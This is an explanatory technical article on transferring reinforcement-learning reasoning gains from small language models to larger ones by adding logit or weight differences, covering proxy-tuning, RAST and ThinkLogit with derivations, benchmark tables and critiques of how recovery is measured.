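# Transferring reasoning gains from reinforcement learning by adding logit or weight differences to other models

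## What is transferred, and how survival is measured

Transfer by difference is a way to reuse one language model's training in another. Researchers subtract the model as it was before training from the model after training, then add the difference to another model that never had that training. They can subtract either the scores the models give to possible next words (logits) or the models' internal parameters (weights). The method interests researchers because reinforcement learning, which is behind much of the recent progress in machine reasoning, is expensive, and developers have to repeat it on every new model. If the difference transferred fully, a laboratory could train one small model and use the difference to improve many large ones.

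In the experiments so far, only part of the gain carries over. How much depends on the models, the kind of difference and what the experimenters count as success. Some researchers reason that if a small model's difference helps a much larger model, reinforcement learning probably changed something simple that models of all sizes have in common.

### From logits to answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers and multiplies that list by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out in its definitions. The product is one score per token, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

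p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, because it cancels between the numerator and denominator, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 2.5 higher is about 12 times as likely.

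The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A toy model in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the string "The best" a probability of 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22, or about 0.1%, where the last factor is the probability that the string ends there. Logarithms turn such products into sums, so the mathematics of transfer mostly uses log-probabilities.

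### Post-training and verifiable rewards

Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, and this pretraining produces a base model. Everything they do to it afterwards is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from a score. Many released models went through all three, so the difference between such a model and its base model combines their effects.

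Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using rewards from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics answer matches the known solution. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the post-training of a family of open models. Its procedure keeps the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the learned model of human preferences with a checking function.

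A common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where "policy" means the model seen as a rule for choosing tokens. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and scores each by how far its reward is from the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The standard version then divides these scores by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

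Every reinforcement learning update needs fresh answers from the model being trained, so larger models take more compute to train. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of about 320 hours on 32 A100 GPUs for a 1,500-step run on a 7-billion-parameter model, twice the time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Adding logits and adding weights

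Call the model before and after the training the source pair, and the model that receives the difference the target model. The first method works on logits, afresh for every token:

new logits = target's logits + λ × (trained source's logits − untrained source's logits)

All three models receive the same text. Softmax turns the combined logits into probabilities, and the program picks a token and appends it to the text. The factor λ scales the added logit difference and is usually 1.

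In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, reinforcement learning has taught the source model to stop and check its work, so the logit difference favours "Wait".

| Token | Target's logit | Probability | Logit difference | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 2.0 | 63% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| "Wait" | 0.5 | 14% | +2.0 | 2.5 | 64% |
| "Therefore" | 1.0 | 23% | −0.2 | 0.8 | 12% |

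With λ at 0.5, "Wait" would reach only 35%, and with λ at 2 it would reach 95%. If the target's logit for "So" were 8.0 and the other logits stayed the same, adding the same difference at λ = 1 would raise "Wait" only from 0.06% to 0.67%, and the target would still write "So" 99 times in 100. At λ = 1, the odds of "Wait" against "So" grow by a factor of about 12 in both cases. That is enough to change which token the target usually writes when its probabilities are fairly even, but it has little effect when one token already dominates.

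A large enough difference can still override the target model. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used a small model that had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer. Adding that model's logit difference to larger models that had never seen the format made them follow it in more than 99.7% of their answers.

The logit method needs the models' scores for the whole vocabulary and a correspondence between their tokens. Liu and colleagues let the target come from another model family if the vocabulary is the same. If the vocabularies differ, one has to be mapped onto the other. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) does this by having the models work in bytes. In its experiments, a source pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the combination beat both the Llama model and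 the small trained model.

The method also requires running three models whenever the result is used. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) count one pass through the large model and two through small ones for every token. They made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast by having the small trained model draft several tokens ahead for the other two to check in a single pass.

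The second method adds the parameters themselves, once, before the target writes anything:

new weights = target's weights + α × (trained source's weights − untrained source's weights)

Each weight in the target changes by α times the change in the weight at the same position in the source. Every array of weights must therefore have the same shape in both models. The models also need a related ancestry, since there is no reason to expect weights at the same position to have the same function in two networks with separate histories. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, who gave the operation its usual form in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), choose the scaling factor α by trying values on held-out data. The result is a single ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than the target did.

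### Why adding logits is a reasonable thing to do

It is not obvious that one model's scores should mean anything when added to another's. The usual justification comes from a form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers and penalises drift from the starting model. Write x for the question, y for the answer, r(x, y) for the reward, π₀ for the starting policy and π for the policy in training. Training then maximises

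average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that π writes, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Now define a new policy:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for question x add up to one. Solving the definition of π\* for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π\*, the starting policy times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives this argument, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it in a few lines.

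Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log π\*(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The left side is the policy shift, the log-probability of an answer after training minus its log-probability before. It equals the reward up to a scale factor and a constant that depends on the question. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) bases a training method on this identity and calls β times the shift an implicit reward.

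Multiplying the target's probability for each answer by the exponential of the source pair's policy shift, then rescaling, gives the target's own policy reweighted by exp(r/β). This is exactly the optimum the target would have reached if trained on the same reward with the same β. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. The addition can use logits directly because they differ from log-probabilities only by a constant at each position, which softmax cancels.

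By the same derivation, multiplying the shift by λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ, so λ = 2 imitates training with half the penalty. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this to preview how a model would behave at many penalty strengths without retraining it.

### Where the argument stops being exact

Actual training rarely meets these conditions. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) writes the RLVR objective as the average reward, with no penalty for drift. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the outcome of new training runs by adding up old policy shifts, and lists missing penalties and incomplete training among the limits of its method. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a paper on transfer, presents the identity as true of an idealised optimum.

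Mitchell and colleagues reply that any tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely the one its own policy shift defines. Because this is true of every tuned model, it guarantees less than it seems to. The reward for which the small model is optimal may well favour correct answers, but it also reflects everything else that the training happened to change, such as length, layout and habits that suit only a small model.

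The size of the shift is uncertain too. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward. Feng and colleagues point out that neither this scale nor β can be recovered from the two finished models, so setting λ to 1 is a convention.

Generating one token at a time introduces a separate approximation. The derivation concerns whole answers, and applying it exactly would require computing Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. Practical versions instead add the shift at each token and renormalise with softmax, without accounting for how the target would continue after that token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that, at the optimum, β times a token's shift equals its immediate reward plus the change in expected future value that it brings. That expected value is based on how the source model would continue, and the target may continue differently.

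In an invented example, a small model and a large one each open half their answers with "Wait" and half with "So". The small model is right 60% of the time after "Wait" and 10% after "So", while the large model is right 90% of the time after either. β is set so that exp(r/β) is 4 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. At the small model's optimum, "Wait" has a weight of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 = 2.8 and "So" has a weight of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the model opens 68% of its answers with "Wait". Adding its shift token by token makes the large model do the same. Reinforcement learning on the large model would have kept its use of "Wait" at 50%, because the opening word doesn't affect its accuracy. The increase is harmless here, since the large model is right 97% of the time with either method. A long answer may contain hundreds of such choices, and each changes the text that the next one depends on.

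Hamidieh and colleagues measured the gap between the token-by-token version and the exact one on three combinations of rewards, using 96-token answers from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The KL divergence between the two versions ranged from 0.62, with two rewards combined, to 2.72, with eight rewards at a higher strength. Correcting for the gap moved the average reward by no more than 0.03 standard deviations, and the exact version was farther from the directly trained model than the token-by-token version was in all six settings. These results are reassuring, but the rewards were for features of style such as sentence length, and all the models shared a starting model. Reasoning answers can also run to thousands of tokens, so the gap could grow much larger.

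### Three origins

Weight and logit differences were in use before they were applied to reasoning, and their first results come largely from training other than reinforcement learning. Ilharco and colleagues called the weight difference a task vector. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Adding the vectors of two image tasks produced one model with 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. Both experiments used supervised training and applied the vectors to the same model they were derived from, which is much easier than transferring them to a new one.

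Mitchell and colleagues introduced the sum of log-probabilities as emulated fine-tuning. To find out what pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute, they combined a large base model with the difference from a small source pair, and a small base model with the difference from a large pair. With GPT-4 as the judge, the first combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models, but it improved helpfulness less. Two of their three model families had only supervised fine-tuning, and the third, Llama 2, had both supervised training and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

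Liu and colleagues called the same sum proxy-tuning and ran it on standard benchmarks. With a source pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, it closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its official chat version across five tests. The result was weaker on reasoning. On arithmetic word problems, the base model scored 9.6%, the combination 32.0% and the chat version 51.8%, so the combination closed 53% of the gap. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported the first test on reasoning learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

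### Three measures of survival

Liu and colleagues use "gap closed" and Ouyang and colleagues use "recovery rate" for the same measure, the target's gain from transfer divided by its gain from direct training. It shows how much of the gain a developer gives up by skipping the expensive direct training run. However, computing the rate requires that run, and if the run is poor, the transfer looks more successful than it should. The rate is also unstable when direct training gains little. If that gain is two points, an error of one point in the transfer score changes the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

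The transfer ratio divides the target's gain by the source pair's gain. It doesn't require running RL on the target directly, but it is biased against strong targets, which have less room to improve. The source baseline is the score of the trained source model used alone. A transfer that scores below this baseline is pointless in practice, because the small source model is already available and takes less compute to run.

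These invented scores show how far the measures can part:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Source pair | 15 | 50 |
| Target, with transfer | 42 | 49 |
| Target, trained directly | 42 | 52 |

The recovery rate is high, at 7 out of 10, or 70%, but the transfer ratio is only 7 out of 35, or 20%. The source model scores 50 on its own, so anyone who wanted the best answers without another training run would use it alone.

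Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they transferred programming skill from a source model that had been further pretrained on code and scored 68.9% by itself. Transfer raised the 13-billion-parameter target from 33.7% to 65.7%. A directly trained model scored 78.6%, so transfer recovered 71% of the gain but left the target below the source. The 70-billion-parameter target rose from 62.0% to 70.7%, which beat the source but was only 32% of the gain from direct training, which reached 89.2%. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this disagreement between the two measures by giving the small tuned model a score of zero and the large tuned model a score of one, so any positive score is an improvement on the source.

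Those programming figures are pass@10, where pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A transfer can look good at one value of k and poor at another. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model scores higher on pass@1, by 50% to 40%, but on pass@8 it still scores 50% while the second scores about 98%.

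None of these scores measures whether the target has changed as direct training would have changed it. Hamidieh and colleagues separately measured how far their predicted models were from models trained on the same reward. Where the older runs had used GRPO, the predicted model was closer to the trained model than the starting model was in all 32 cases. Where they had used preference training on fixed answers, the predicted model earned most of the reward but was closer in only 13 of 32 cases.

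## Adding a small model's logit difference to a larger Qwen model

Ouyang and colleagues presented RAST ("reasoning activation via small-model transfer") at NeurIPS in 2025. It adds logits in the same way as proxy-tuning but uses a new kind of source pair, a small base model and the same model after training with reinforcement learning alone. As a result, nothing transferred to the target model came from supervised examples.

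Ouyang and colleagues base the method on the hypothesis that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's predictions unchanged and alters only a few tokens that steer the reasoning, such as those that begin a check or a change of approach. If so, the adjustments might depend little on the model's size, and a large model could use those that a small one had learned.

### Predicting the trained model's text

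To test the hypothesis, they took 50 solutions that a trained model with 32 billion parameters (32B) had written to problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They fed each solution to the untrained base model and checked at every position whether its most likely next token matched the solution's. The share of matches, which they call the path coverage rate, was 95.22% for the 32B base model, 95.60% at 14B and 96.03% at 7B. They name only the 32B models when describing the test, so the smaller base models may have been given the same solutions or ones written by their own trained versions. The mismatches were mainly on tokens that belong to habits such as checking a result or abandoning a wrong step. *ReMiT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in log-probabilities, with large gaps between a base model and its reinforcement-learned version on only a few tokens.

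A match rate of 95% understates the change. The trained 32B model's answers to MATH500 average 659 tokens, so a mismatch rate of 4.78% comes to about 31 tokens per answer. Any of these mismatches might change the rest of the solution, but the test doesn't show this because the base model continues from the trained model's text after each one.

The test also lacks a comparison with text by an unrelated model. A base model would probably agree with most of the tokens in any competent solution, because much mathematical writing is easy to predict, with equations repeating from line to line. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 95% is due to reinforcement learning having changed little. Experiments that swap tokens between base and trained models test the hypothesis more directly.

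Ouyang and colleagues then repeated the test with the combined model, which adds the logit difference between two small models to the 32B base model. Path coverage rose from 95.22% to 96.37%, removing about a quarter of the mismatches. The same method recovers up to 95% of the accuracy gain on MATH500. The combined model therefore seems to reach right answers largely without reproducing the choices of a directly trained model.

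In one worked example, they also measured how much the addition changed the target's predictions at each token. The KL divergence was usually below 1 but reached 837.9 at the word "check". An ordinary KL divergence that large would require logit differences spanning at least 838, far more than language models normally produce, so the number may show where the predictions changed but is an unreliable measure of how much.

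### The source pairs and the benchmarks

The main experiments use Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The trained versions come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied GRPO to ten base models without a supervised stage first. Each run used about 8,000 problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with none for formatting. The four Qwen models in RAST, from 1.5B to 32B, were all trained on the harder levels of MATH. Source and target therefore went through nearly the same procedure, which makes the comparison with direct training unusually fair.

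The runs differed in one setting, the weight β of the penalty for drift, which was 0.0001 for models up to 14B and 0.001 for larger ones. According to the derivation that justifies adding logits, a 14B difference would need a λ of 0.1 to imitate the 32B run. But the derivation also implies that, with a β of 0.0001, the optimal policy would favour right answers over wrong ones by a factor of e^10,000, and the trained models still get many problems wrong. The runs ended far from that optimum, so the derivation gives little guidance on what λ should be or how well the transfer should work.

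Ouyang and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout. They tested on MATH500, GSM8K, 675 problems from OlympiadBench, 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems from Minerva, and two American school competitions, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). They sampled 32 answers per problem and averaged the accuracy, except for the untrained base models, which generated one answer per problem with greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token).

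### Gains for the 32B model

The table gives accuracy in percent for the 32B target. The averages in the last row are calculated from the scores above them.

| Benchmark | Before | With 1.5B difference | With 7B difference | With 14B difference | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
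| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Average | 45.3 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 58.8 |

With the 14B difference, the target scores within a point of direct training on MATH500 and GSM8K and slightly above it on Minerva. On AIME, the hardest of the six benchmarks, it is more than nine points behind. The recovery rate is 95% on MATH500 and 62% on AIME, and averages 84.8% across all six. The 7B difference recovers 63.4% on average.

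The 1.5B difference recovers much less, and the published rates overstate how much. Ouyang and colleagues report a recovery rate of 84.1% on Minerva, but the scores in the same table give (25.1 − 21.0) / (33.6 − 21.0), or 33%. Correcting this entry lowers the average from 36% to 27%.

Ouyang and colleagues write that stronger targets generally recover more, but that too large a gap between source and target may hurt. With the source pair held fixed, their scores show only the harm from a larger gap. The 7B difference recovers 83.9% on the 14B target and 63.4% on the 32B. The 1.5B difference recovers 45% on a 7B target, 37% on the 14B and 27% on the 32B.

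The method looks better when measured by the transfer ratio, which is the larger model's gain divided by the smaller model's gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the 14B model's average by 10.2 points, and adding its logit difference to the 32B model raised that model's average by 10.9 points, a ratio of 107%. Adding the 7B model's difference to the 32B model gives a ratio of 75%.

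### The trained source model on its own

The trained 14B source model scores 78.2% on MATH500 and averages 53.5% over the six benchmarks, well above the untrained 32B model. Ouyang and colleagues don't subtract this source baseline from their recovery rates, but their scores are enough to calculate it. The third column below gives the share of the target's gap that the trained source model closes by itself, calculated as if its scores were the result of a transfer.

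| Source and target | Recovery rate with transfer | Gap closed by trained source alone | Average score with transfer | Average score of trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B to 32B | 84.8% | 65% | 56.2 | 53.5 |
| 7B to 32B | 63.4% | 30% | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| 7B to 14B | 83.9% | 69% | 52.0 | 50.9 |

The trained 14B model alone closes about 65% of the gap between the untrained and trained 32B models, and the transfer adds about 20 percentage points. The 7B model alone closes about 30%, and the transfer adds about 34 points.

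The larger addition for the 7B pair comes mostly from GSM8K. The trained 7B model scores 91.9% on that benchmark, slightly below the untrained 32B model. Direct training gained the 32B model only 2.6 points there, so this small deficit counts as −46% of the gap. Without GSM8K, the transfer adds 19 percentage points for the 14B pair and 21 for the 7B pair. In plain accuracy, it beats the source model by 2.7 points for the 14B pair and 2.8 for the 7B pair.

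These leads are small, but all three combinations beat their source model on all six benchmarks. Some margins are tiny, such as on AMC, where the 14B target with the 7B difference leads the trained 7B model by 0.2 points. The 32B target with the 7B difference averages about the same as the trained 14B model alone, which has less than a third of the combination's parameters.

Some of the lead might also come simply from combining two models with different strengths. Comparing the method with a plain average of the trained 14B model's logits and the untrained 32B model's logits would show how much the subtraction contributes.

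The 1.5B difference recovers the least, but in one respect it is the strongest evidence that a small model's difference can help a larger model. According to Zeng and colleagues, the trained 1.5B model scores 59.0% on MATH500, below even the untrained 7B model, so the 32B target can't have improved from 68.6% to 73.7% by copying its answers. Something in the difference was useful to a model about 20 times as large, though not necessarily skill at mathematics. Zeng and colleagues observed that base models often fail to stop when they should and follow instructions poorly, and training that fixes these faults would raise the scores of models of any size.

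### How firm the scores are

Using greedy decoding for base models and sampling for the rest probably understates how well the transfer works. Zeng and colleagues tested the 32B base model on AIME both ways, and it scored 10.0% with greedy decoding and 4.5% averaged over 32 samples. The 7B and 14B base models also did worse when sampled. A lower starting score would add the same number of points to the gains from transfer and from direct training, which would raise any recovery rate that is below 100%.

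Chance is a bigger worry, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points and a greedy run attempts each problem only once. The 32B base model solved one of the 30 problems in Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation and three in Zeng and colleagues'. Using three as the baseline would cut the AIME recovery rate with the 14B difference from 62% to 47%. Averaging over 32 samples reduces sampling noise for the other models, but not the noise from which 30 problems were chosen.

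The same benchmark produces the study's most striking rate, 123% for the 14B target with the 7B difference. The directly trained 14B model scored only 14.4% on AIME, below the trained 7B model's 15.6%, so the transfer's score of 16.2% was enough to make it look better than direct training.

Zeng and colleagues report Minerva scores for the trained 7B, 14B and 32B models that are 8 to 13 points higher than those Ouyang and colleagues report for the same models, even though Ouyang's group adopted Zeng's procedure for extracting and matching answers. Direct training improved the 32B model by only 12.6 points on this benchmark, so a comparison of scores from different papers could be wrong by as much as the improvement being measured. Comparing scores within one table is safer.

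Prompts also complicate the results for the 1.5B pair. Zeng and colleagues trained their smallest Qwen models with a plain prompt that asks the model to think step by step, and the larger ones with a chat template that asks for the final answer in a box. In a note to their results, Ouyang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains from the 1.5B difference to a mismatch between the prompts used in transfer and in training, but their appendix says they chose the plain prompt for this pair to match its training. Either way, the source pair and the target suited different prompts, so the low recovery can't be attributed to the difference in size alone.

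### Llama and programming

Ouyang and colleagues ran two smaller tests outside the Qwen mathematics models, each within a single model family. In the first, adding the logit difference from a trained 8B Llama 3.1 model improved the 70B base model on all six mathematics benchmarks. Scores rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500, and by 1.2 to 4.4 points on the other four.

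There was no directly trained 70B model to compare against, so the recovery rate can't be calculated. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the trained 8B model alone scored 79.2% on GSM8K and 23.0% on MATH500. The combination scored higher on both, though its scores come from a different paper. On GSM8K, the target model gained 26.1 points, compared with 39.5 for the source pair, a transfer ratio of 66%.

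GSM8K and MATH improved the most. Ouyang and colleagues accept that this may be because Zeng and colleagues trained the Llama model on their easiest set of problems, which came from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH. If the logit difference carried a general ability to reason, the gains should have been spread more evenly, although the hardest problems may have been too hard for the target model.

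The second test was on programming. It added the logit difference between a pair of 7B models from Code-R1, a project that applied reinforcement learning to code, to a 14B version of Qwen2.5 with a long context window. The 14B model alone and the combination both used greedy decoding, so the comparison is cleaner than in the first test.

| Benchmark | Problems | Before | With 7B difference |
|---|---|---|---|
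| HumanEval+ | 164 | 82.3 | 85.4 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 880 | 34.3 | 37.6 |

The gains amount to 5, 26 and 29 more problems solved, which shows that adding the logit difference helps with code. The study gives no score for the trained 7B model alone or for a directly trained 14B model, so it is unclear whether the transfer is worthwhile compared with using either of those models.

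### Several attempts at each problem

The combined model compares better with the directly trained model when each gets several attempts per problem than it does on average accuracy. To estimate pass@k, Ouyang and colleagues drew k of the 32 answers they had for each problem, and repeated the draw ten times. The 32B target with the 14B difference added matched or exceeded the directly trained model's pass@k on all six benchmarks. It sometimes beat the untrained model too on AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. They suggest that adding logits from several models acts as an ensemble and so produces more varied solutions.

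Under majority voting, where the most frequent of the 32 answers counts as the model's answer, the directly trained model kept a clear lead over the combined model on AIME and AMC. The combined model can produce the right answer to a hard problem in some of its attempts without making it the most common one. This matters little to a user who can check answers automatically, since any correct attempt will do, but a user who needs one reliable answer loses part of what reinforcement learning provides.

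Ouyang and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the base model already had. Zeng and colleagues, who trained the models, argue that it does more than reorder answers the base model would have produced anyway. In their runs, it raised the pass@k of Mistral Small 24B by 13 to 30 points for k up to 128.

### Which differences transfer well

Ouyang and colleagues looked for a property of the logit differences that would explain why some transfers work better than others. They fed solutions by the trained 32B model to source pairs of several sizes and computed each pair's logit difference at every token of the solutions. Each difference is a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. They compared the lists from different sizes by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their magnitudes.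 Averaged over the solutions, the similarity was higher for the pairs of sizes with higher recovery rates.

The correlation fits the idea that transfer works when training has changed the small and large models in similar ways. The evidence is limited, however, because four model sizes form only six pairs, and sizes that are close together tend to have both similar differences and high recovery. The correlation is also of little practical use, because a developer needs a trained version of the target model to compute the similarity, which makes the transfer unnecessary.

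Adding a constant to all the logits changes the cosine similarity but not the output probabilities, because softmax cancels the constant. The published formula doesn't remove such constants, so two logit differences could look similar partly because they share an offset.

In an early experiment, adding the logit differences of the 14B, 7B and 1.5B pairs together to the 32B model gave about 75.6% on MATH500, against 80.7% with the 14B difference alone. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the three pairs encode much the same behaviour, so that adding the weaker ones contributes little new and does some harm.

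The strength of the addition, λ, matters less than where the logit difference comes from. On MATH500 the best λ was 0.5, and accuracy stayed reasonably high between 0.3 and 1.5. The main experiments used 1.0, so they may slightly understate how well the method can perform. But choosing λ by its score on the test problems would also have biased the results, so the fixed value is easier to defend.

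Ouyang and colleagues believe that the logit difference activates habits of checking, backtracking and trying alternatives. They counted words associated with these habits in the answers and found that the transfer moved the frequencies towards those of the directly trained model. But Zeng and colleagues found that such word counts track actual behaviour poorly, and used GPT-4o to identify the behaviours in the solutions instead. By that measure, the 7B and 32B Qwen models already checked and backtracked often before training, and training changed this very little. More frequent checking is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 32B model's gain.

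Answer length transfers more readily than accuracy. On AMC, adding the 1.5B difference raised the 7B target's average answer length from 756 tokens to 1,363, well above the directly trained model's 1,075, but closed only 38% of the accuracy gap. With the 14B difference, the 32B target averaged 592 tokens per answer on MATH500 and 1,165 on AIME, close to the directly trained model's lengths. These answers are short compared with the thousands of tokens many reasoning models write, so the study offers little evidence on whether the addition stays reliable over a very long solution.

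### Memory and running time

Ouyang and colleagues estimate that RAST needs as little as half the GPU memory of direct training. They calculated this from model sizes and typical overheads rather than measuring it, and assumed that the optimizer's data would be stored in CPU memory. Their formula counts three copies of the model during training, including a critic, which estimates the value of partial answers. GRPO doesn't use a critic, so the formula overstates the memory needed for both direct training and training the small source model.

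In exchange, every answer takes more compute to generate. With a 32B target and a 14B pair, each token passes through 60 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as with a directly trained 32B model. With a 7B pair, the total is 46 billion. Ouyang and colleagues report that one run through MATH500 or GSM8K takes about 30 minutes on eight A6000 GPUs, but they don't give the 32B model's speed alone for comparison.

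Liu and colleagues found that generation with a 13B target and a 7B pair took about 2.4 times as long as with a directly tuned 13B model. With a 70B target and the same pair, it took about 1.5 times as long as with a tuned 70B model. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, added a 1.5B pair to a 32B Qwen model, and generation slowed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second on the same two GPUs. In each case the three models ran one after another, and generation took 15 to 25% longer than the increase in parameters alone would suggest. If this pattern holds, the 32B target with the 14B pair would take a little over twice as long per token as the 32B model alone.

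Running the three models in parallel removes most of the delay but not the extra computation. A pilot version by Liu and colleagues was about as fast as a directly tuned model, but used three GPUs instead of one. The extra models add computation to every answer, whereas direct training is done once. The method therefore suits a model that will be used lightly, or a developer who wants to preview the effect of reinforcement learning before paying for it.

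## Guiding large models towards long reasoning, in text and images

RAST left open whether a logit difference stays useful over very long answers. ThinkLogit (Zhang et al., Findings of ACL, July 2026) tests whether a logit difference can make a model that answers briefly reason at length. Most of its results use a source model trained by imitation. One experiment instead transfers what a model learned through reinforcement learning, and the gains are much smaller.

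### A source model that learned by imitation

The untrained source is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model for mathematics. The trained source is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that base model on long solutions from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuning was supervised, although DeepSeek-R1 itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The target is the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which is about 21 times as large, and λ is 1.

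Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and averaged the accuracy. Besides AIME and AMC, they used the hardest level of MATH500, 198 PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The averages in the last row are calculated from their scores.

| Benchmark | Trained source alone | Target alone | Target with transfer | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
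|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH500, level 5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |
| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

The target's average rises by 7.5 points, or 21.5% of its starting score. The recovery rate is 30%, measured against R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is the same target trained directly on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

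The combination outscores both models on every benchmark, though it leads the small model by only 0.4 points on AIME 2025. Choosing the better model for each benchmark would average 37.5, five points below the combination, so the target gains something that neither model has alone.

The token limit makes the small model look weaker than it is. When Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) let it write up to 32,768 tokens in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, it scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, 22.3% on AIME 2025 and 71.5% on AMC. All three scores are higher than the combination's, though the sampling settings differed and the combination might also improve with a higher limit. But the 1.5B model can write four times as many tokens for about a sixth of the computation, so it may be the better choice on these tests.

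A larger source helps a lot. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the source, the target reached 35.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.9% on AMC, recovery rates of 68% and 64%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the difference carries reasoning ability and not just a writing style. But the same caution applies, because the 7B model scored 52.3% and 91.5% on its own in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests.

### The reinforcement-learning test

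For the reinforcement learning experiment, Zhang and colleagues used two other source pairs. One is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after training on a single mathematics problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each training batch with copies of the problem and applied GRPO. Training on their best problem raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. The target for this pair is again the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

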